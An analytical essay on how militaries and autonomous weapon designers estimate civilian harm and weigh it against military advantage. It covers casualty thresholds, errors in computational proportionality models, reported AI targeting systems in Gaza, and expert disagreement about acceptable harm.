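A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that the department stopped using the values in 2018 and removed them from its doctrine because they were neither effective nor useful. A training syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a newer edition of the instruction, dated July 2024, but does not indicate that the values have returned. Rules of engagement for a particular operation could still require senior approval for strikes expected to harm civilians, even without a standard term for the number.

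Critics of removing the number argue that it made commanders think about civilians. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, told Defense Daily that there was strong evidence that lower values led to less civilian harm. David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, replied that a limit of zero far exceeds what the law requires and prolongs wars, which gives groups such as Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. He is right that the law is less strict. Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, notes that policy often permits less harm than the law does, and cites NATO's campaign in Libya, where the limit was zero civilian casualties. Neither Woods nor Deptula offered figures that would settle whether a stricter limit saves lives overall.

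An approval rule is harder to apply to an autonomous weapon, because the weapon may have no contact with its operators when its estimate of civilian harm exceeds the threshold. Its designers have to either make it hold fire in that case, which turns the threshold into a hard constraint, or let commanders approve higher numbers before launch, when they know least about who will be at the target.

### Who is there, and how sure the attacker is

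To estimate how many people are in a building, US analysts start with tables that regional commands prepare. The tables give typical population densities for homes, schools, hospitals, shops and other buildings, with separate columns for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. Analysts are supposed to use better information when they have it, such as observations of people's daily routines.

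The tables can be badly out of date. Marc Garlasco, who worked on US targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team used historical census figures. He later worked with an American university to use mobile phone data to show when people were in an area. Phone data is more current, but it misses anyone who doesn't carry a phone, including most small children.

War also changes where people are. On 17 March 2017, US aircraft attacked two snipers on the second floor of a building in west Mosul, and more than 100 civilians died. The Pentagon concluded that the bomb had set off explosives planted by Islamic State. Defense Daily reports that bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and that the officer who approved the strike did not know so many people were inside. The investigating officer found that the approving officer would not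 have authorized the strike if he had known. A table of ordinary residential densities would not have helped, because it describes peacetime occupancy.

Estimating civilian harm also requires deciding who counts as a civilian. The Joint Chiefs tell analysts to include people whom the enemy has forced to act as human shields and people whose status as shields is unclear. They exclude voluntary shields, whom the United States regards as taking a direct part in hostilities, a position many lawyers dispute. Two systems could therefore produce different civilian counts from the same camera footage if they follow different rules about who is a civilian.

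An estimate of six casualties might come from a week of observation or from an old census, and a commander can't tell which from the number alone. The 2009 instruction limits one source of error by requiring imagery no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if there are no signs of change. It also requires analysts to tell the commander about the assumptions and uncertainties behind the measures they used to reduce harm. A machine would need to include the same information with its estimates, at least as a range with probabilities.

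Lawyers disagree about how probable a harm must be before it counts in the proportionality assessment. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that abstract discussions tend to treat certainty as a threshold, so that harm counts once the attacker is "certain enough" of it. A designer who took this literally might set the threshold at one half, and the system would then ignore a 10 per cent chance of killing 40 people.

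### What an average hides

Two possible strikes have equally valuable targets. The first is certain to kill 4 civilians. The second has a 10 per cent chance of killing 40 and otherwise kills nobody. Both have 4 expected deaths, since 0.1 × 40 = 4, so a limit of 5 expected deaths would permit both.

| Measure | Certain to kill 4 | 10% chance of killing 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 4 | 4 |
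| Most likely number of deaths | 4 | 0 |
| Chance of more than 5 deaths | 0% | 10% |
| Deaths in the worst case | 4 | 40 |

A rule that refers to "expected casualties" doesn't specify whether an analyst should report the most likely outcome or the worst case. Reporting the most likely outcome will make a risky strike look harmless, while reporting the worst case will send the same strike to a higher authority, even though both figures are arithmetically correct.

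The difference grows when a force repeats the strikes. Ten strikes of the certain kind kill 40 people. Ten independent strikes of the risky kind also kill 40 on average, but have a 35 per cent chance of killing nobody. A commander who orders only a few risky strikes may therefore see no deaths and conclude that the estimates were too high.

Some people will prefer the risky strike because it will probably kill no civilians, while others will avoid it because 40 deaths at once can wipe out several families and overwhelm the nearest hospital. Expected value cannot resolve that disagreement. The risky strike is also more sensitive to error in the estimated probability. If the true probability is 15 per cent, the expected number of deaths is 6, which exceeds the threshold.

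The source of the 10 per cent also matters. If the force doesn't know whether 40 people are sheltering in the building, another hour of observation might settle this, and the duty to take feasible precautions may require the force to wait. If the doubt is about whether stored ammunition will explode, watching the building won't help. If a system keeps only the average, its operators cannot tell from it whether waiting would be useful.

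In 2015, Dutch air strikes on a car-bomb factory in Iraq ignited a nearby munitions depot, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians, according to ProPublica's *Empty Seat*. The grain warehouse near the clinic presents the same danger on a smaller scale. A useful estimate for a strike on the warehouse would give the harm if the ammunition explodes, the harm if it does not, and the probability of each outcome.

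### Indirect and psychological harm

People can also die because an attack destroyed something they depended on. If a strike cuts off electricity, water pumps stop, hospitals run on generators until the fuel runs out, and disease may spread weeks later. Lawyers call these reverberating effects.

In principle, analysts can estimate them with a chain of probabilities. For the clinic, a rough version would be:

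expected indirect deaths = chance that the clinic closes × urgent cases it would have treated × added risk of death per case

Suppose a strike has a 20 per cent chance of closing a clinic that treats 50 urgent cases a month, and that going without treatment adds 4 percentage points to each patient's risk of death. If the clinic would stay closed for a month, the expected number of additional deaths is 0.2 × 50 × 0.04 = 0.4. If it would stay closed for a year, the number is 4.8. The period counted can therefore affect the estimate as much as the weapon does, and sensor data cannot determine which period to use.

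Gillard divides the legal question into whether the attack would cause the harm and whether an attacker could reasonably foresee it. The ICRC likewise holds that attackers must consider foreseeable reverberating effects. The US Department of Defense's law of war manual is narrower and excludes harm that is too remote, although it would count patients who die soon after an attack on a power plant because their hospital has lost electricity.

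The wording of Article 51(5)(b) favours the broader view, because it requires the military advantage to be "concrete and direct" but the harm only to be expected. However, a commander may know little about a city's water network, and what happens later depends on other people, including repair crews, aid agencies and the enemy. These are good reasons to give a distant effect a low probability or a wide range, but weaker reasons to enter it as zero, as a system does when it has no field for the effect.

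The status of psychological harm is less settled. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* reports on a 2016 meeting where about 20 experts discussed potentially controversial kinds of incidental harm, including illness, mental harm, economic losses and displacement. Gillard counts disease as injury and sees no reason in principle to exclude mental harm, though she accepts that it is hard to identify and measure. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), legal experts' statement of the law on cyber operations, excludes inconvenience, irritation, stress and fear.

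These positions are compatible if ordinary fear is distinguished from lasting mental illness. Almost every air strike frightens people, so counting fear would raise every estimate but do little to distinguish one attack from another. Post-traumatic stress disorder is a diagnosable condition that can disable a person for years, and the treaty refers to "injury to civilians" without limiting it to physical injury. Forecasting is the harder problem, because an analyst would need to know how many people will see or hear the strike, how many of them will become ill, and how much of that illness to attribute to this strike rather than the rest of the war.

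Maathuis, in *Genetic Algorithms for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, tested whether software could include psychological harm. Her method repeatedly mutates and recombines candidate policies and keeps the better ones. Each policy labels 54 combinations of harm and military advantage as proportional or disproportional. The best policy matched her preset rules in all 54 cases with physical harm alone, and in 52 with psychological harm included. Both errors involved medium psychological harm and high military advantage. The test measured agreement with those rules and used no outcomes from real attacks. A program can use a rating of low, medium or high psychological harm easily enough, but nobody yet knows how to produce that rating reliably.

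### Comparing estimates with outcomes

Armed forces rarely compare the civilian harm they predicted with the harm that occurred. Garlasco told Defense Daily that the US military never checks predicted deaths against actual deaths, because it stopped the ground investigations it had once conducted in Afghanistan. The Pentagon replied that so many factors affect civilian casualties that statistics on a single estimation tool are generally impractical. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and said such statistics were needed because predicted and actual harm differed.

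Forecasts for individual strikes are not published, so outsiders can only compare their own counts with the military's later ones. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq for *The Uncounted* (2017), a *New York Times Magazine* investigation. Amnesty International and Airwars jointly studied the 2017 battle for Raqqa in Syria, where Amnesty's researchers visited more than 200 sites. Airwars used local reports and other public material to study the 2025 US campaign in Yemen.

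| Campaign | Official figure | Independent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, from 2014 | Civilian deaths in about 1 strike in 157 | Deaths in about 1 strike in 5 in the sample from northern Iraq |
| Raqqa, 2017 | 159 deaths acknowledged by April 2019 | More than 1,600 deaths |
| Yemen, 2025 | 153 deaths | At least 224 deaths |

ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports 153 civilian deaths in Yemen, most of them from two strikes. A force that judged the campaign by a typical strike would have missed most of the harm. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's total for the year leaves out deaths from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

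Both kinds of count have weaknesses. Military investigators have strike logs and classified aerial video, but the video doesn't show people under a collapsed roof, and officials may reject a report that they cannot match to a logged strike. Investigators on the ground can find graves, photographs and survivors, but they often arrive months later and may struggle to tell which air force dropped a bomb or whether a dead man was a fighter. Khan and Gopal's sample came from a few areas of heavy fighting, so its rate may not hold for the whole campaign. In Raqqa, Amnesty verified 641 names on the ground, while much of the rest of the total relied on reports from several sources. Remote monitoring covers more strikes but depends on what local people manage to publish.

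These weaknesses could explain part of the differences, but are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap in Raqqa, where even the number of names verified on the ground was four times the official figure. A system calibrated on official counts would probably predict too few deaths.

Khan's later investigation for the *New York Times*, in 2021, points to one reason. At the sites she and her colleagues visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents but accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. If a force has mistaken a family for fighters, its first report may record them as enemy dead.

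The United States now has fewer people to look for such errors. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports that the Pentagon cut its civilian protection centre from 40 staff to nine, and that those who remain may not investigate incidents such as the strike on the school in Minab. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) adds that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. A defence official quoted by The New Republic described the Maven Smart System as a better layer of protection. Before the cuts, Central Command warned that reducing the staff would make misidentification more likely, according to a memo seen by ProPublica. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon may now partly revive the programme. Software may well produce assessments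 faster, but checking their accuracy still requires someone to find out how many people died.

### Reported systems in Gaza

The best-known accounts of software, casualty thresholds and mass targeting being used together concern Israel's campaign in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous insiders, and Israel disputes important parts of it.

In November 2023, the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* described the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings as targets. In April 2024 they reported on Lavender, which they said rated how likely individual people were to be members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Their sources, six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war, said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people and that another program alerted the military when a marked person entered his family home.

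The officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was a man. The army had reportedly checked a sample and found Lavender correct about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700, and estimates of civilian harm would not normally have counted them.

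*The Guardian* published the same officers' testimony, so its report is not independent confirmation. A *New York Times* investigation in December 2024 is stronger evidence for the thresholds. Its reporters reviewed dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. They reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. Before the war, the limit had often been zero and had rarely reached 10. The newspaper also reported that the military tightened some of the rules from November 2023.

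The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts must independently verify each target, and officers assess the expected advantage and civilian harm of each strike. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It acknowledged to the *New York Times* that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had consistently followed the law.

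Separate investigations and documents therefore provide fairly strong support for the higher thresholds. There is much less evidence for the 20-second reviews. The military's reply describes what its procedures require but does not establish how long officers actually spent on each review, which matters for whether their approval amounted to human control. The reports also do not establish how many strikes received such a short review.

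Both investigations also describe crude estimates of how many people were at home. The *New York Times* reported that officers often relied on mobile phone activity across a wide area instead of watching the building. According to the officers who spoke to *+972 Magazine*, if the army believed that half of a neighbourhood had left, the software would count a house with ten residents as holding five. But families tend to leave together, so five could be the correct average for such houses even if each one held either ten people or none.

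## Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

After a force predicts the harm to civilians, it has to weigh that harm against the military advantage. A human commander can do this without using numbers, but a program needs the harm and the advantage in a form it can compare.

### Two values and five tests

The model by Zurek and colleagues filters out unlawful targets and also scores every option on military advantage (MA) and civilian well-being (Civ), which includes lives, health, possessions and infrastructure. Civ falls as incidental harm rises, so a high score is good on both. Each value can combine narrower ones. For example, MA might combine ground gained and disruption of enemy activity.

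Nobody knows beforehand exactly what an attack will do, so the model uses expected scores. For each option, it lists the results that have a reasonable chance of happening and computes

expected score = sum of (probability of each result × score of that result).

Suppose destroying all the ammunition in the grain warehouse would score 8 for military advantage (MA). If the force waits until night, there is a 60 per cent chance that all the ammunition will still be there and a 40 per cent chance that the armed group will have moved much of it, in which case the strike would score 3. The expected MA of the night strike is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.

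An option then has to pass five tests:

1. Lesser-harm target. The option fails if another offers the same MA with a higher Civ. This is the rule in Article 57(3).
2. Proportionality. The option passes if MA ≤ p × Civ, where p is a number that marks the limit of acceptable harm.
3. Minimisation. The option passes if no other option has a higher MA × Civ.
4. Goals. The option must reach the minimum that the commander has set for each value, such as an MA of at least 5.
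5. Treaties. The option must pass the filter for banned weapons.

If several options survive, the model ranks them by MA, on the assumption that commanders want the most useful of the lawful attacks.

The lesser-harm test requires the two military advantage scores to be equal, which computed scores almost never are. A depot in open desert that scored 5.99 would not count as an alternative to a warehouse in a town that scored 6.00. In their 2022 companion paper, Kwik and colleagues instead write "approximately equal", which is closer to the treaty's "similar military advantage". A designer would still have to decide how close two scores must be.

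### A formula printed the wrong way round

Suppose the force has three options against the warehouse. Option A is to strike by day. Option B is to strike at night. Option C is to strike at night but only at the end furthest from the clinic, which would spare much of the ammunition. With invented scores and p = 10, the tests for proportionality and minimisation give these results:

| Option | MA | Civ | p × Civ | Is MA ≤ p × Civ? | MA × Civ | Highest product? |
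|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.2 | 2 | No | 1.6 | No |
| B | 6 | 0.5 | 5 | No | 3.0 | Yes |
| C | 3 | 0.9 | 9 | Yes | 2.7 | No |

Only C passes the proportionality test and only B passes the minimisation test, so the model allows no attack at all.

An empty result need not be a mistake, since the law may well forbid every option. But as printed, the test gets harder to pass as the military advantage grows, which is the reverse of the law. B would pass if the ammunition were less valuable and its MA fell from 6 to 5, even though the strike would harm the same people just as badly. An attack with an MA of 1 and a Civ of 0.1 would also pass, despite doing severe harm for almost no benefit.

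This is very probably a slip. In their own prose, Zurek and colleagues describe an option as illegal when its harm is excessively high relative to its MA. The companion paper also has the test the right way round. There, an option is legal if

IH / MA ≤ p,

where IH is incidental harm, and the minimisation test selects the option with the lowest IH / MA. The 2023 paper replaces IH with Civ, which it describes as inversely proportional to harm. Taking that literally, IH = 1 / Civ, and the proportionality test becomes

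MA × Civ ≥ 1 / p.

The 2023 paper made this conversion correctly in its minimisation test but not in its proportionality test. The conversion works for minimisation because the lowest IH / MA corresponds to the highest MA × Civ.

An option is proportionate when MA × Civ is at least k, where k = 1 / p. With k = 2, A fails because its product is 1.6, while B and C pass. With k = 1.5, all three pass. B has the highest product, so it is now the option the model allows in both cases.

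The choice of k matters most when A is the only option, perhaps because the group will empty the warehouse before dark. With about forty people in the clinic, the force would then hold fire if k were 2 and attack if it were 1.5. Neither the model nor the treaty gives a reason to prefer one value to the other.

### Faults that remain after the correction

The minimisation test compares each option with all the others, including options that fail other tests. Suppose the commander's goals require an MA of at least 7. Only A meets them, but B's higher product eliminates A. B then fails the goals test, leaving no lawful attack in the model's output. An option that used a banned weapon could eliminate a lawful one in the same way. Running the goals and treaty tests first, and comparing only the options that pass, would solve this.

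The test can also favour the more harmful of two options. B does more harm than C but wins because it achieves twice the military advantage. Kwik and colleagues defend this on the grounds that commanders may reject a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage. That is reasonable within limits, but the formula sets none, so an option with an MA of 40 and a Civ of 0.1 would beat both.

Converting well-being to harm causes a less obvious problem. If Civ can't exceed 1, then 1 / Civ never falls below 1, and even a strike that harms nobody counts as doing some harm. With k = 2, the model would treat a harmless strike with an MA of 1.5 as disproportionate. Kwik and colleagues would skip the test when an attack poses no risk to civilians, but the test would still apply to a strike that only broke one window.

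A designer could instead define harm as 1 − Civ, which makes it zero when nobody is hurt. The ratio of harm to advantage is then 0.1 for A, 0.083 for B and 0.033 for C, so the minimisation test selects C instead of B, even though the scores and the legal rule are the same. A reviewer could easily overlook the choice of definition because it looks like a technical detail.

### The reasonable commander

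The law gives a partial answer to who sets k. Lawyers ask whether a reasonable commander, in the same circumstances and with the same information, could have made the same judgement. In *Galić*, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia similarly assessed proportionality by asking what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected.

Zurek and colleagues imagine the enemy's high command meeting either in a hotel full of guests or in a museum full of art. Equally reasonable commanders might disagree about whether to attack. A commander who attacks the hotel has to show what harm and advantage he or she expected, and must not have weighed them unreasonably, but does not legally have to state the exact weight given to each injured civilian. The Asser Institute's *New Working Paper on Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under IHL*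 (2022) describes a related model by Zurek and three other colleagues, and lists the reasonable-commander standard among the legal and ethical issues that such models raise.

In the model, the standard gives a range for k. If reasonable commanders would use anything from 1.5 to 2, an attack that scores 3 is lawful and an attack that scores 1 is not. Option A scores 1.6, so either decision is defensible. But a program needs a single value, and a designer who enters 1.5 applies the most permissive defensible judgement to every strike the system considers, whereas some commanders in a human force would be stricter.

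Lawyers and philosophers disagree about what an attacker should do when an attack is neither clearly proportionate nor clearly excessive. In a paper on whether autonomous weapons can comply with proportionality, the philosopher Zając (2023) points out that the statute of the International Criminal Court makes an attack a crime only if the harm is "clearly excessive". He contrasts this with the legal philosopher Adil Haque's view that harming civilians is wrong unless the attacker can justify it, so combatants should refrain from any attack that is not clearly proportionate. Haque's rule would put k at the top of the range.

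Reasonable commanders may also disagree about MA. The advantage must be concrete and direct, which Zając takes to mean ground gained and enemy forces weakened. It does not include the attack's effects on alliances or reputation. The size of the advantage depends on the plan. Destroying one tank may matter little unless the tank blocks the road that a major offensive will use. Senior officers know about the offensive, but a platoon commander may see only that the tank threatens the platoon, or that it costs far more than the missile that would destroy it.

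People disagree even when both sides of the comparison are human lives. Zając discusses an American captain who came under fire with two wounded men and fired missiles into a house he knew contained a mother and child. He had first tried to drive the occupants out by other means. The philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that a state must give roughly equal weight to the lives of its own soldiers and those of enemy civilians. On that view, the captain's decision may have been acceptable if his men would otherwise have died, but Zając concludes that it would not have been if the house had held two mothers with two children each.

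### How far experts agree

The reasonable-commander standard works best if reasonable people give fairly similar answers. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019) tested this in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) followed with an academic article on the same experiment, *Unreliable Protection*.

The researchers questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 members of the American public. Each participant read about two attacks, in random order, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small air base. The descriptions made clear that the same advantage could not be gained with less harm. Participants first said whether the target was legitimate. Those who thought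 so could then answer that the attack was permissible only if it endangered no civilians, permissible with almost any number of civilian deaths, or permissible up to a number of deaths that they had to specify. They could also decline to answer.

Most academics and officers gave a number, while the public split fairly evenly between the two extreme answers and a number. The experts therefore seem to have understood the principle better, since it rules out both extremes for a target of real value. On average, they also accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as one would expect under the law.

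But their numbers differed widely. The table gives the median answer for the maximum acceptable number of civilian deaths, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

| Target | Academics | Officers | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy headquarters | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (30 to 200) | 47.5 (10 to 100) |
| Small air base | 50 (15 to 100) | 50 (20 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

For the headquarters, a quarter of the academics would have accepted no more than 50 civilian deaths, and another quarter would have accepted 500 or more. More than half would have accepted an attack expected to kill 100 civilians, but that number was well over the limit for at least a quarter. The table also leaves out everyone who gave an extreme answer.

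Nationality affected the experts' answers, but academic discipline and, among officers, combat experience made no real difference. American academics and officers tended to accept more deaths than their counterparts from other countries and disagreed more among themselves. Statman and colleagues proposed a lenient standard for agreement, under which the gap between the upper and lower quartiles should be no larger than the median. None of the national groups of experts met it for either target. Academics from outside the United States came closest, with a gap of 1.15 times the median for the headquarters, compared with 5.43 times for American officers.

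Some participants also saw a version that mentioned 30 civilian deaths before asking for their judgement. The number was irrelevant to the right answer, but it influenced the academics and the public. The researchers found no such effect among the officers.

The experiment probably overstates how much people disagree about the weighing itself. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who commented on the results, attributed part of the disagreement to participants' different estimates of what the attack would achieve. A real commander would know much more about the headquarters than a short description can convey. But commanders also have to estimate the advantage, so this source of disagreement would not disappear in practice.

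In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon asked 331 lawyers and legal academics about targeted killings and found that relevant facts affected their judgements of proportionality. But people can agree that a fact should raise or lower the acceptable number of civilian deaths and still start from very different numbers.

Another commentator on the 2019 report, the law professor Amichai Cohen, thinks looking for a number is a mistake. In his view, the rule protects civilians mainly by making commanders gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings and investigate afterwards. He observes that the few defendants international courts have convicted of disproportionate attacks had also failed to take precautions, and that no court has convicted anyone solely because the number of deaths was excessive. If Cohen is right, a system that searches thoroughly for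 less harmful alternatives and records what it checked might protect civilians better than one with a carefully chosen k.

### What a model would learn from people

Zurek and colleagues suggest two ways to produce the scores for MA and Civ. Designers can write a formula based on factors such as the weapon's characteristics and the numbers of soldiers and civilians present. Or people can score many possible results of attacks, and a machine-learning model can learn to predict the score people would give a new one. With either method, someone would still have to choose p.

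A designer could try to avoid that choice by asking experts for the maximum acceptable number of deaths and training a model to predict their answers. In the experiment, the academics' median for the headquarters was 125, but a few enormous answers raised their mean to 2,027. A model trained to minimize squared error learns to predict the mean, and one trained to minimize absolute error learns to predict the median. If both were trained on these answers, with nothing else to distinguish them, the first model would permit about 16 times as many deaths as the second.

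The limit also depends on which experts are chosen. Officers would have given the second model a limit of 50 instead of 125, and a panel of Americans would probably have produced a higher limit than a panel drawn from other countries. If the screen where people enter their answers happens to show a number, some of them will give answers closer to it. A weapons reviewer would therefore need to know who labelled the data, what they saw, and how the designers combined their answers.

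Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, note that IHL requires investigators to consider only the information available at the time of the decision. People who label past attacks to train a targeting model should do the same. If they know that a strike killed a family, they may mark it as disproportionate even though nobody could have foreseen the deaths, and the model would then learn to judge attacks by their outcomes.

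Zając doubts that military lawyers and ethicists could currently supply enough properly solved cases for a machine to learn from. He also thinks a limited set of examples could not teach it the strategic and political factors that senior commanders consider.

Experts do agree about extreme cases, which suggests a narrower use for a learned model. It could estimate what share of a panel would accept a given attack, reject the attack if almost nobody would, and refer disputed cases to a commander. Such a model would be useful as decision support, but in an autonomous weapon with no link to a commander, it would have to reject every disputed attack.

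Other researchers build the judgement into the model in advance. Maathuis's genetic algorithm relied on rules she had preset for the weights. *Modelling the Influential Factors Embedded in the Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* uses a Bayesian belief network, which links military, technical and social factors by probabilities and updates the result as information arrives. This handles uncertainty better, but someone still has to specify how strongly each factor affects the conclusion.

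*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) shows how far a model's assumptions can shape its results. Its simulation tracks a proportionality score as a human and an AI system learn to work together. The score starts slightly positive, but under high uncertainty the military advantage falls below zero while the harm stays high. This happens partly because the model makes military advantage depend on how much authority the AI system has, whereas in law the value of destroying a warehouse does not depend on how much a commander trusts the software.

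Maathuis (2026) finds that military decision-support models still rarely attempt an automated proportionality assessment. According to a second conference paper by Maathuis (2026), those that do often use a fixed threshold or a linear trade-off, which doesn't capture how the judgement changes over time and from place to place. For example, the formula MA × Civ ≥ k can be recalculated whenever the scores change, but the threshold k stays the same throughout a war.

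### Leaving the weighing to people

Zając accepts that software without human-level understanding could not judge whether harm is excessive. He argues that autonomous weapons could still comply with proportionality in many settings if people did the weighing beforehand or if no weighing were necessary.

The most cautious approach is to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians. An attack there can't cause excessive civilian harm, and Kwik and colleagues would likewise let a system skip the proportionality test in a purely military environment. Zając thinks this would allow most attacks at sea and almost all attacks in the air, as well as some in deserts, jungles, polar regions and fortified areas. Commanders could also mark out a zone and a period in which they expect no civilians. Like Arkin, Zając expects machines to take risks that nobody would ask of a soldier, such as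 letting the enemy shoot first.

He may be too optimistic about the air and the sea. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Civilians also fish in contested waters and herd animals across deserts. The assumption that an area will be free of civilians is a forecast, and it becomes less reliable the longer a weapon waits there.

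A commander who understands the target's value could also approve a particular strike before launch by deciding how many civilian deaths would be acceptable. The machine would only estimate the harm and compare it with that limit. Zając sees little difference between this and the targeted strikes that air forces already carry out. He adds that a machine would have no motive to adjust its estimate, whereas a pilot who wants the strike to go ahead might adjust it without noticing. With even a weak radio link, the weapon could send its estimate to the commander and wait for a decision.

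Such approval is valid only while the target keeps its value. Suppose a commander accepts up to three deaths to destroy the warehouse, and trucks take most of the ammunition away an hour later. If the machine still estimates two deaths, which is within the limit, it would attack a nearly empty building. Zając replies that a human pilot who was out of contact might also act on outdated orders. That is true, but the pilot might see the trucks and understand what they meant. Designers could reduce the problem by giving every approval an expiry time and a description of what must still be at the target.

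Zając proposes "price tags" for conventional wars of attrition. Before the fighting, a force would set an acceptable level of incidental harm for attacking each type of military equipment. A hypothetical list might allow two civilian deaths for a tank, five for a long-range rocket launcher and none for a supply truck. Unlike the casualty threshold in US doctrine, a price tag would authorise an attack.

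The idea suits a war of attrition because each side tries to destroy as much of the other's equipment as it can, so one tank is worth roughly as much as another. It also makes the force easier to supervise, since a legislator could read the whole list and ask why a rocket launcher is worth five lives.

Zając's list would allow the same civilian harm for destroying a tank whether it was leading an assault or had broken down behind the lines. Zając's example of a tank blocking a vital road shows how much the context can change a tank's value. Like the casualty threshold, the list applies to each attack separately, so it sets no limit on total deaths. A force could reduce both problems by allowing less harm for each target, limiting the total and letting commanders revise the list for each operation, but this would bring back much of the human work the list was meant to save.

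### The objection to using numbers

The most basic objection to all these models is that civilian lives and military advantage share no scale. In Zając's example, most people would doubt the sanity of someone who claimed that it was acceptable to make seven families homeless to save one life, but not eight. Sensible people might say that saving Notre-Dame cathedral would be worth one life or ten, but a thousand seems clearly excessive. Sulitzeanu-Kenan had hoped that the experiment would reveal the coefficient that converts military value into an acceptable number of deaths. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, he concluded that "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

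The formula does not need a common unit, because k could link military advantage and well-being as a price per kilogram links money and weight. But multiplying two scores makes sense only if each scale has a true zero. The Celsius scale does not, which is why 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. If the people who score military advantage start their scale four points higher, the MA of the three options becomes 12, 10 and 7. The products are then 2.4, 5.0 and 6.3, so C replaces B as the best option even though nothing about the strike has changed. Zurek and colleagues do not show that people score military advantage from a true zero.

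The scores also look more exact than they are. If A's true MA could be anywhere from 6 to 10, and its Civ from 0.15 to 0.25, their product could be from 0.9 to 2.5. An accurate output would be that A may fall on either side of any plausible limit, but a busy commander would find "1.6, proportionate" much easier to act on.

Coarser categories don't remove the difficulty. One proposal that Zając reviews classifies both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial, and treats an attack as proportionate when the two match. Arkin proposed a larger grid of the same kind. Zając observes that people would then argue about what counts as "moderate" instead of what counts as "excessive".

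Critics also worry about how numbers affect the people who use them. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, traces the use of quantification in targeting from the Vietnam War to current AI systems. It argues that relying too heavily on computational models may displace the contextual judgement that proportionality requires and make civilian harm seem normal. Even if every estimate were accurate, an officer who sees that a strike is within the limit on expected civilian deaths may stop asking whether the target justifies any civilian deaths that day.

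The legal scholar Taylor Woodcock concluded that decision-support systems could not make the contextual and value-based judgements that proportionality requires, according to the Asser Institute's *New publication: the influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023). Language models have advanced a great deal since then and can discuss the context of a strike at length, but that doesn't show they weigh it well, and some tests don't measure this. A sample question in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark for the military use of language models, describes a strike likely to cause 15 civilian casualties for a "significant" advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the force takes feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer by knowing the rule, without deciding whether 15 casualties would be excessive.

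Another criticism applies to the legal rule as much as to the machines. *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* argues that proportionality and AI decision support fit together easily because both weigh harms against benefits, and that both encourage people to turn the world into data. If so, keeping a human in charge would not be enough to stop quantification, because a human who follows the rule already reasons in a similar way. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment with academics and officers, looks for an alternative in virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express. That may help in training officers, but it is hard to see how a programmer could use it.

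Defenders of formal models can reply that commanders make the trade-off anyway. A commander who approves one strike expected to kill five civilians and rejects another has implicitly applied something like k. Leaving k unwritten doesn't make it fairer, and Zając cites evidence that commanders tend to overestimate the advantage of their preferred moves and to value their own troops above civilians, especially civilians of the enemy's nation.

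A written numerical limit is easier to examine than an officer's intuition. Investigators could apply it to a hundred past strikes and look for cases in which the force had treated similar civilians differently. They could also use a test that Kremnitzer recommends to human commanders, which is to ask how many deaths among one's own civilians would be acceptable if the enemy stood to gain a similar advantage.

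This is a good argument for using a model to check human decisions, but a weaker one for letting the model decide, because people can inspect only a small part of the model. Kwik and colleagues would allow deep neural networks to produce the scores, which explicit rules then compare. Anyone could verify that 1.6 is less than 2, but it might be impossible to find out why the network gave the clinic's patients and staff a Civ of 0.2.

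Zurek and colleagues point out that even an automatic score reflects human judgement indirectly, since people write the formula or label the training data. They leave open whether this amounts to human control. If it does, the control is remote, because the people who labelled the data would have known nothing about this clinic or the district that depends on it.

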